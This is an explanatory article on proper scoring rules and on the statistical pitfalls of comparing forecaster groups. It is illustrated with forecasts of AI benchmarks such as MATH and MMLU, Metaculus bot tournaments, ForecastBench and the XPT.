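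Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule strictly proper if misreporting always worsens the expected score (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005).

The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability of "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected score is

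$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Her report does not affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. She therefore gets her best expected score by reporting her belief, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln *p* for a "yes" and ln(1 − *p*) for a "no". The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative. The same forecaster expects a log score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which rises as *p* approaches *q* from either side, so the log score is also strictly proper. Some writers reverse the sign so that lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work does so, but Metaculus uses the version in which higher is better.

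Imagine that one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 9%:

| Score and outcome | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 9% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.960 | 0.828 | 0.132 |
| Brier, event does not happen | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | 0.0077 |
| Log, event happens | −3.91 | −2.41 | 1.50 |
| Log, event does not happen | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |

If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 2% scores only slightly better than one who said 9%. It takes about 17 such results to make up for one event that does happen under the Brier score, and about 20 under the log score. A short contest can therefore easily pick the wrong winner. If the true chance is 9% on each of twenty independent questions, there is a 15% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster who said 2% wins.

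The two scores also treat small probabilities differently. If an event happens, the Brier scores for forecasts of 40% and 60% differ by 0.20, which is more than the difference between 2% and 9%. The log scores for 40% and 60% differ by 0.41, less than a third of the difference between 2% and 9%, because the log difference depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. People who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about which small number is right, so the log score is better suited to questions about rare harms. Metaculus prefers log scores for a similar reason, since one of its goals is to forecast "consequential tail events".

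Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that. Metaculus therefore limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

### Scores for numeric forecasts

Most benchmark questions ask for a number. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to them:

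$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the result will be *x* or less, and the term after the minus sign is 1 if the result *y* was *x* or less, and 0 if not. The organiser in effect treats the forecast as answers to many yes-or-no questions (will the score be 50% or less, 51% or less, and so on) and adds up the Brier scores. Forecasters get the best expected score on each question by reporting their honest probability, so doing this also gives them the best expected total.

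The METR question would use a coarser version, which *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation for the scoringrules software package, calls the ranked probability score. In the earlier example, the five levels were 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours and the result was ten hours. An entrant who gave probabilities of 95%, 80%, 45%, 15% and 3% for reaching those levels would score 0.27, the sum of five Brier scores. Three-quarters of that comes from the 45% for 12 hours. If the organiser cancels a level, its Brier score drops out of every entrant's total.

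CRPS has the same units as the result, and lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error (the distance between the forecast and the result), so an organiser can use it to compare people who gave one number with people who gave a full distribution.

The log score for a numeric question is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual result. On a benchmark, that density is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to the one-percentage-point range around the result.

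Two hypothetical forecasters each predict a benchmark score with a normal distribution. Forecaster A expects 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and Forecaster B expects 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The actual score is 72%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from mean to result | 32 points | 17 points |
| Distance in standard deviations | 2.1 | 3.4 |
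| Forecast chance of 72% or more | About 1 in 60 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 23.7 | 14.2 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −5.9 | −8.3 |

Gneiting and Raftery give the CRPS of a normal forecast in closed form. With the sign set so that lower is better, it is

$$\sigma\left[z\left(2\Phi(z) - 1\right) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \quad z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

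where *μ* and *σ* are the forecast's mean and standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution. When the result is far above the mean, this is close to the distance between them minus 0.56*σ*. A was 32 points away and gets back about eight for admitting more uncertainty. B was 17 points away and gets back about three. B therefore wins on CRPS by being closer.

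The log score depends only on the density each forecaster gave to the actual result, 72%. A's density there was about 11 times B's, so A scores better, even though A also thought 72% was very unlikely.

B was overconfident, which both scores penalise. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, B would have had a CRPS of 11.7 and a log score of −4.7, beating A on both. The scores differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence compared with a forecast that is simply too low.

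Statisticians have argued over which approach is right. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's 1979 view that only the probability near the true value should count, and report that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for being close. CRPS seems the better main score for benchmarks, because the official result can depend on small measurement details. When the OSWorld answer moved from 66.3% to 72.6%, a forecast of 66% with a standard deviation of 2 would have lost 5.4 log points, more than twice the gap between A and B. Its CRPS would have worsened by five percentage points, about the size of the revision.

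The organiser should choose the main score before the results are known, and publish both scores. If they rank the groups differently, readers should know that the ranking depends on the formula.

### Comparing scores across questions

A Brier score of 0.2 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts concern exactly the same situations. A safety researcher's average score on benchmark questions therefore can't be compared directly with a superforecaster's average on elections.

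Peer scores compare forecasters on the same question. On Metaculus, the peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's:

$$\text{Peer}_i = \frac{100}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(\ln p_i - \ln p_j\right)$$

*N* is the number of forecasters, and each *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If three people gave 2%, 5% and 9% to an event that happened, their peer scores are −121, +16 and +105. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, but they are still proper because forecasters can't change other people's log scores by changing their own forecast.

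A peer score depends on the competition, so +10 among novices may show less skill than −5 among professionals. An organiser comparing safety researchers with generalists should therefore score everyone in one pool. Metaculus normally averages scores over the time a question is open, which also rewards people for answering early. A "spot" score, which uses only the forecasts standing at one chosen moment, suits a group comparison better.

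CRPS needs adjusting before it can be averaged across questions, because it is measured in each question's units. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast missed FrontierMath by 0.7 percentage points and AI revenue by $14.4 billion. An average of those two numbers would be meaningless, and expressing revenue in millions would make it dominate the result. Log scores don't have this problem when comparing forecasters, because a change of units shifts everyone's score on a question by the same amount.

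One solution is a skill score, which measures how much smaller a forecast's error is than a simple baseline's, as a fraction of the baseline's error. A forecast that revenue would stay at the $4.7 billion respondents saw would have missed by $25.7 billion. The median forecast's error was 44% smaller, so its skill score was 0.44. On FrontierMath, the median forecast's skill score was about 0.95.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper. The baseline's error depends on the result, so errors are penalized more on questions where the baseline does well, and a forecaster may score better by shifting their forecast towards the baseline. It is safer to divide each CRPS by a number fixed in advance, such as the typical yearly change on similar benchmarks.

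#### Unanswered questions

Metaculus gives 0 for an unanswered question. Since 0 is the average peer score, a good forecaster who skips a question misses out on points, while a bad one avoids losing them. An organiser using Brier scores would need another rule, because 0 is a perfect Brier score.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, two bots had average scores in the top five but answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranked entrants by total points, so they finished 41st and 21st. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus uses totals to reduce the noise from bots that get lucky on a few questions.

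Total points would be a poor way to compare groups, because a group could lose just by having busier members who answered fewer questions. The main comparison should include only people who answered every question. As a check, the organiser can fill in unanswered questions with the median across the whole contest and see whether the result changes. Neither method makes the comparison fully fair if one group skipped the hardest questions far more often.

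### Calibration and interval coverage

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But they can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In the spring tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes", so someone who answered 33% to all of them would have been well calibrated. Proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness, which means concentrating forecasts on a narrow range of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

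For numeric forecasts, the simplest check is interval coverage. If someone gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of them should contain the result. With only a few questions, coverage is weak evidence of one person's calibration. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer of five independent results will fall within their 80% ranges.

Asking hundreds of people the same question does not solve this problem. If they all give similar ranges, a single result will make nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. In the AI Digest survey, 87% of respondents' ranges contained the RE-Bench result and 58% contained the revenue result, so the survey provides two observations about the respondents' calibration on these questions, not hundreds.

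People can also raise their coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery propose, penalizes width, and a lower score is better. For an 80% range, it adds one point for each percentage point of width and ten for each percentage point by which the result falls outside. If the result is 72%, a range of 50% to 70% scores 40, with 20 points for width and 20 for the miss. A range of 30% to 80% contains the result but scores worse, at 50.

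### Why a group's median usually beats its members

Suppose three people forecast 50%, 60% and 90%, and the result is 72%. Their errors are 22, 12 and 18 points, an average of about 17. Their median forecast, 60%, is off by only 12 points. Two people guessed too low and one guessed too high, so combining their forecasts cancelled part of the error.

If the three had said 40%, 50% and 60%, the average error and the median's error would both have been 22 points. Taking the median doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, and it can even hurt. With forecasts of 40%, 41% and 70%, the average error is about 22 points and the median's is 31, because the median leaves out the one forecast that was nearly right.

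The average of a group's probabilities never scores worse than its members do on average under the Brier score, the log score or CRPS. The median has no such guarantee, but a few extreme forecasts affect it less.

Group size also matters. If each person's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 8 points and a personal part with a standard deviation of 10, the total error has a standard deviation of 12.8 points for one person, 8.6 for the average of ten people's forecasts, and 8.1 for the average of a hundred. A median of ten superforecasters therefore has a large advantage over a single AI safety researcher even if the individuals are equally skilled, but a group of a hundred has little advantage over a group of ten.

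The same issue came up when the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters in *How well can large language models predict the future*. A reader objected that the institute had compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd, and suggested comparing individuals with individuals or crowds with crowds.

Adding forecasters to a group helps only if they are reasonably good. In the spring tournament, teams of the best two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but performance fell as teams grew beyond ten. The pattern was starker in the summer. Metaculus scores a team of bots against a team of human professionals, with 0 meaning a tie and negative scores meaning the professionals did better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports scores of −0.26 for the ten best bots and −12.08 for all 274.

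Metaculus chose its bot teams using questions that the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot qualify. Comparisons of experts with superforecasters also need to account for selection. Superforecasters have by definition passed a test of accuracy, which most experts have not taken, so they may win because of that selection rather than because expert knowledge is weak. An organiser could check this by selecting the most accurate experts on one set of questions and comparing them with superforecasters on another.

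### Baselines that a group should beat

Beating another group is not much of an achievement if both lose to a simple rule. The simplest rule is to predict no change. This is a good test for quantities that drift up and down, but a weak one for the highest score on a benchmark, which can't fall unless someone corrects it. If the record is 60% when forecasts are made and 83% when they are scored, every forecast above 60%, even 100%, has a smaller error than a forecast of no change.

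Extending the recent trend is a harder baseline to beat, but the organiser has to say exactly how to extend it. Suppose a record rose from 80% to 90% last year. A straight line gives 100% next year. Extending the growth in the odds (the number of tasks solved for each one failed) gives about 95%, because the odds rose from 4 to 9 and another increase of the same proportion takes them to about 20. The choice of starting year matters too, as the two doubling times for METR's horizons showed. An organiser who picks the trend rule after seeing the result can make either group appear to beat the trend.

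The crowd's median is even harder to beat. On Metaculus, the median of all forecasters, weighted toward recent forecasts, has ranked in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Entrants could do well just by copying it, so Metaculus often hides it when a question opens.

Few benchmark questions have an active prediction market, but when one does, a group that can't beat the market price adds little that a reader couldn't look up. Some questions on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the AI systems can see the current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that by 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that no forecaster had beaten the price by enough to rule out luck.

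### AI forecasters as a yardstick

AI systems now forecast well enough to serve as a baseline too. For the summer 2026 season, which Metaculus reported in December, Wilson found that ten professional forecasters beat the team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Points are 100 times the difference in log scores, so if the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, a 0.26-point lead means the professionals gave it about 50.1%.

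The two-sided *p*-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not show that they are equally accurate. If Wilson used the same kind of test as Metaculus did in the spring, the *p*-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have a modest advantage.

The contest has become closer. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

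The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. The one-sided *p*-value for its overall comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity. In an earlier comparison by the institute, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081.

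Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, disputed the July claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the gap grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions over the same days.

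Neither result is specifically about forecasting AI benchmarks. Metaculus's questions range from petrol prices to elections and sport. ForecastBench draws many of its questions from economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that all ForecastBench questions are yes-or-no, whereas AI benchmark forecasts are mostly numeric. In the spring tournament, the bots did beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions, but the sample was small.

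An organiser can test how well an AI system predicts benchmarks by entering it in the contest with the same information and deadline as the human entrants. If it beats both safety researchers and generalists, even the better group has shown little that the system couldn't provide cheaply. Entrants should also say how much they used AI, since two groups that copied the same system's forecasts would look equally skilled.

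It is hard to compare AI models with human forecasters on contests that have already finished. The training data of a 2026 model may include the 2022 MATH results, so its predictions of them could reflect memory rather than forecasting skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives such leaks as one reason to distrust claims of AI superiority that rest on questions whose answers were already public.

### Five benchmarks are not five independent tests

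Because benchmark scores tend to rise together, five wins in one year may show only that a group was right once, about the pace of progress. A standard calculation shows how much this matters. For each question, take the difference between the two groups' scores. Suppose these differences all have variance *v*, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The variance of their average over *n* questions is

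$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

With *m* independent questions, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If *r* is 0.6, five questions are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Fifty are worth about 1.6, and no number is worth more than 1.7. Questions from different years help much more. If the years are independent, five benchmarks in each of four years are worth nearly six independent questions.

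The figure of 0.6 is invented, and the true correlation may be lower. But even at 0.3, five questions are worth only 2.3.

Correlation also makes winning every question weaker evidence that one group is better. If two groups are equally good, the chance that a particular one wins all five questions is about 3% when the questions are independent, and about 20% when *r* is 0.6 and the differences follow a normal distribution.

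The Metaculus results give a rough idea of how much evidence is needed. In the spring, the professionals' 1.25-point lead over the bots had a margin of error of about 3.6 points on 99 questions. If results on benchmark questions vary as much, 1.5 effective questions would give a margin of about 29 points. Even the professionals' 20-point lead in 2025 would then be too small to distinguish from luck.

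Another thousand forecasters in each group would show more precisely what each group believed, but there would still be only five benchmark results to score them against. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it considers highly correlated, which stops one topic from dominating the score but doesn't add evidence.

### A checklist for comparing two groups

Anyone who reads that one group out-predicted another on AI benchmarks can check the following:

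- **Membership.** Did the organiser assign people to groups before the results were known, and by occupation, timelines or stated risk?
- **Selection.** Did both groups qualify through past accuracy, or only one?
- **Questions and dates.** Did both groups answer the same questions with the same information available?
- **Group size.** Does the comparison set a median against a median, with similar numbers of people behind each? If one group is much larger, the organiser can draw many random samples of the smaller group's size from it.
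- **Score.** Did the organiser choose the formula in advance, and does the same group win under another proper score?
- **Missing answers.** Does the result hold among people who answered everything?
- **Confidence.** How often did each group's 80% ranges contain the result, and how wide were they?
- **Baselines.** Did the winner also beat a trend rule fixed in advance, the crowd's median and an AI forecaster?
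- **Margin of error.** Does it allow for questions that move together, or does it treat every forecast as separate evidence?
- **Dependence on one result.** Does the same group still win after removing any single question, and after removing any single year?

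## Professional forecasters and one researcher on MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt's contest would fail several of these checks. It is still worth describing in full because writers on AI often cite its first result, a very large forecasting error on MATH, as evidence that forecasters underestimate progress. The contest uses domain expertise as a proxy for being an AI safety researcher, and the main expert is Steinhardt himself.

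The contest took entries on Hypermind from August 2021 until the end of September. Four questions were about benchmarks, and two were about how much computing power countries and organisations would use. Entrants forecast each quantity for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prizes totalled $30,000, or $5,000 a question, but only $3,000 was for 2022. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, though the 2022 ranking covered 146 people. By either count, if the 2022 money was split equally among the six questions, the average entrant could expect less than $10 per question for that year.

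| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 (robustness to altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges, and the other two fell inside, near the edges. Steinhardt found the pattern somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI abilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. However, a single robustness score 3.8 points below the forecast is weak evidence that safety was advancing slowly.

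### Minerva and the resolution date

Google published the 50.3% result on MATH, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt gives that date in his first review, but his second calls it a July result. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high and probably wouldn't be remembered as a failure.

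But neither of the forecasters' misses depended on a close deadline. Their median forecasts for MATH were about 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher had already beaten the June 2022 forecast on 8 December 2021, about ten weeks after entries closed, with a score of 60.0% (Steinhardt 2022, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*). Another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, set the 67.5% record in March.

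Google built Minerva by training PaLM, a very large language model, further on mathematical and technical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering. It also attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer as the final one. This majority vote added almost 17 points, according to Steinhardt. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still more than the crowd expected for 2024.

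### Were the forecasters just weak?

Steinhardt considered whether low pay, lack of skill or Hypermind's limit on the width of forecasts explained his forecasters' errors. He later wrote that his funding arrangements had probably led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment. He said the forecasters he got "seemed not super good at AI questions", but better forecasters also made inaccurate predictions.

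Eli Lifland had an excellent general forecasting record. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he reports that he ranked first on INFER, a forecasting site with about 50 professional forecasters in its 2021 season, and ninth on Metaculus. Yet in 2021 he expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd on every question about the speed of AI progress, and the MATH result was even further into the tail of his distribution than the crowd's. He missed two questions badly but still finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, ahead of about half the entrants.

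Lifland thought he had made the same two mistakes on both benchmarks. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and he gave too little weight to how fast scores had risen on other new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, AI systems had passed human performance in about a year and a half. A commenter on Steinhardt's review added the example of LAMBADA, where the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, but acknowledged the benefit of hindsight.

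Steinhardt chose Samotsvety for its track record and its interest in AI, paid its forecasters a high hourly rate, and had them use software that allowed a distribution of any shape. Their 75th percentile for MATH in 2026 was around 50.3%, the record Google had just set, so they saw only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be higher four years later. Samotsvety was Lifland's team, so its forecast isn't fully independent of his miss. But together the two forecasts make it unlikely that low pay or Hypermind's software explains most of the error.

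Habits from other subjects may explain some of the forecasters' error. On MATH, the rule that "things will change more slowly than you think" failed within a year. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that this rule works well for short-term questions but may work badly over longer periods. He adds that forecasters may not know where their intuitions come from, which makes it hard to notice when one has stopped working.

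Lifland's case also shows why a study's choice of stand-in matters. In the same retrospective, he guessed that he would end up putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 20% and 60%. Anyone sorting people by stated risk would call him concerned, though he gave that range after the MATH result, which he said should raise his estimate a bit. If worry about AI simply made people predict fast progress, he should have predicted faster progress than the crowd in 2021.

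#### Would researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt argued in 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been further off than the forecasters were. No researchers had registered predictions, so he relied on indirect evidence. When he first saw the crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH for 2025, he wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He also thought he expected faster progress than most researchers did, and some of his students thought the difference was large. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

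His reaction is the best of this evidence because he published it before the result. The rest is hearsay about a group that never submitted a forecast. The researchers who built MATH had also written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. This sounds pessimistic, but it gave no date, and it was partly right. Minerva was a very large model, but it also used a reasoning method and majority vote of the kind they had said was necessary.

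The 2022 round shows that a paid crowd and some strong generalists badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. It is only weak evidence that domain experts would have done the same.

### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for 30 June 2023. His research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up figures and revising their estimates. Metaculus had opened questions meant to resolve the same way as Hypermind's, so he could compare his forecasts with those of two crowds.

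| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median in July 2022 | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. Metaculus was slightly more optimistic on both, which hurt it a little on MATH and helped it on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better overall, because his error was larger on MMLU than on MATH.

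Hypermind did reasonably well on MATH. Steinhardt thought it did better than he had, since its range was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's distribution, as in 2022, though this time Steinhardt had warned the forecasters. Chinchilla held the overall MMLU record, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which made up a third of the exams. Taking the better model's score on each part gave 74.2%. Steinhardt published this figure in July, four weeks before Hypermind stopped accepting forecasts, and said that Hypermind's median of 72.5% seemed too low.

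Steinhardt's performance looks less consistent when compared with simple trend lines, because he clearly beat the trend on MATH and tied with it on MMLU. He estimated that the MATH record had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% by June 2023. His median was about 12 points closer to the result. On MMLU, he put the past rate at about 1.2 points a month. Adding a year of that to the official record of 67.5% gives 81.9%, almost exactly his median.

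### How far his reasons held

Steinhardt published his reasoning, so readers can check his reasons as well as his forecasts. For MATH, he listed possible improvements to Minerva and estimated that they could add about 21 points, raising the score to 71%, if a large organisation tried. He also got 71% by extending the past trend and assuming that progress would slow to 60% of its earlier pace. He chose the 60% by looking at other benchmarks. Finally, he used the rate at which important papers had appeared to estimate a 12% chance of no significant progress.

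He combined these into a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% after looking at Metaculus. The change increased his error from 1.4 points to 3.4.

The 2023 record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper whose authors had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt then estimated how much each improvement had contributed:

| Source of improvement | Expected gain, July 2022 | Estimated gain, looking back |
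|---|---|---|
| Better balance of model size and training | 4 points, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| Larger model | A couple of points, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| A better method than majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | None that counted |

Steinhardt called his reasoning "good but not great", which seems a little generous. The improvement he expected to add the most did happen, but the rule on training data excluded the method behind it, along with its ten-point gain. He also expected changes in the amount of mathematical training text to raise the score, but they lowered it, because the new model trained on 1.5 billion words and word fragments of such text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. His total was about right partly because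 larger gains elsewhere made up for these two shortfalls.

The right-hand column is also guesswork. OpenAI had published few details about GPT-4's training, and Steinhardt based the eight points for reasoning on a similar technique that had raised scores on an easier mathematics benchmark from 74% to 82%. His figures add up to 18 points and the record rose by 19.3, so his explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

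The researcher did better on MMLU. He had predicted that general improvements in language models would matter more than work aimed at the benchmark, and GPT-4 set the record with no special training for MMLU. He gave a 20% chance that models would use major advances in looking up outside information, and the record-setting run didn't use any. His main error was underestimating how much a larger model would help.

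### What the ranking rests on

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters. He concluded that experts could forecast well with some training and the right incentives, and that superforecasters were too pessimistic about progress on AI benchmarks. Both claims may be true, but the 2023 results are weak evidence for them.

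The ranking uses two questions, but for comparing forecasters they are closer to one result than two, because both depended on GPT-4. GPT-4 itself set the MMLU record, and a version with extra training set the MATH record. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 by six months, both results would probably have been lower, and Hypermind might have moved up the ranking.

The top two sets of forecasts also aren't independent. Steinhardt had seen the Metaculus forecasts before he settled on his own, and he raised his MATH forecast because of them. He didn't change his MMLU median because it already agreed with the crowd. His results show that a researcher who consults a good crowd can do about as well as the crowd, but it's hard to tell how he would have done without it.

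Steinhardt chose to enter after a public miss, and he also judged any ambiguity on MATH, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy". There is no sign that judging helped him. If he had accepted the disqualified method, the MATH result would have been about 80%, near the 68th percentile of his forecast, which would have looked just as good.

He had even less to go on with the XPT, which asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Since nobody yet knew the 2024 scores, he compared the XPT forecasts with what Metaculus predicted for 2024 in August 2023. A well-calibrated group should see results above its 95th percentile about 5% of the time. Metaculus gave the following chances:

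| Chance, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 score exceeds the group's 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |

Steinhardt trusted Metaculus because it had an extra year of information and had just done well. But it had done well on the same two benchmarks, so he was partly grading the XPT groups by how closely they matched Metaculus, which he ranked first. Even if Metaculus was right, the experts were also too confident, though less so than the superforecasters. The actual scores for the XPT's 2024 questions are now a much better test.

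Metaculus's record on these questions is more mixed than the ranking suggests. The last crowd forecast shown for Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* has a 2023 median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, so the result of 69.6% was just below the middle half of the crowd's distribution. The crowd had moved further from the answer since July 2022. Some forecasters may have expected the disqualified method to count. On MMLU, the last median shown for Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, almost exactly right, but GPT-4's score had probably been public for months by then.

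Results on a wider range of questions also give reason for caution. An analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI. The review found weak, inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the error on MATH. A March 2023 study found that Metaculus had worse Brier scores on some AI questions than on its questions overall.

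### The missing rounds for 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt planned to review the results again a year later, but he doesn't appear to have published reviews of the 2024 or 2025 rounds. The matching Metaculus questions closed in June 2025. Metaculus still listed the MATH question as waiting to be resolved in October, and the MMLU question in November.

In a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the highest score by 1 January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. Hypermind's 2021 forecast for June 2025 was 52%. Assuming that Steinhardt's rules would have allowed the same score, that forecast was already at least 40 points too low six months before its target date.

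Metaculus users also forecast too low a score for 2025. In July 2022, when they already knew about Minerva, their median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, about seven points below the record at the start of 2025. Their forecast for 2023 was slightly too high, so a ranking based on 2023 alone could not have shown that they would underestimate progress over three years.

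## Domain experts against superforecasters

Steinhardt ranked the XPT forecasters before the 2024 scores were available. The tournament's organisers have since compared those scores with what experts and superforecasters predicted in 2022. Domain expertise stands in for work on AI safety in the XPT, as it did in Steinhardt's contest, but the XPT has dozens of experts instead of one, and they answered the same questions as the superforecasters in the same months.

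### Who took part

Published accounts disagree about how the XPT's 169 participants divided, some giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and others the reverse. The tournament's full report settles this, because it counts the experts by field and the fields add up to 80:

| Field | Experts |
|---|---|
| AI | 32 |
| Long-run risks to humanity in general | 15 |
| Biological risk | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons | 12 |
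| Climate | 9 |

The other 89 were superforecasters.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. They had no category for AI safety. Safety researchers could be among the 32 AI experts or the 15 people who studied long-run risks, and some of the 32 may have had no interest in safety, so we don't know how many safety researchers took part.

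The recruiting probably favoured people who were already worried. The institute contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That would be about 34 experts across all five fields, not just AI.

### How the tournament worked

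Participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. This description comes from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the results to study whether faster science is worth its dangers. A fourth stage followed, and forecasting ended on 31 October 2022.

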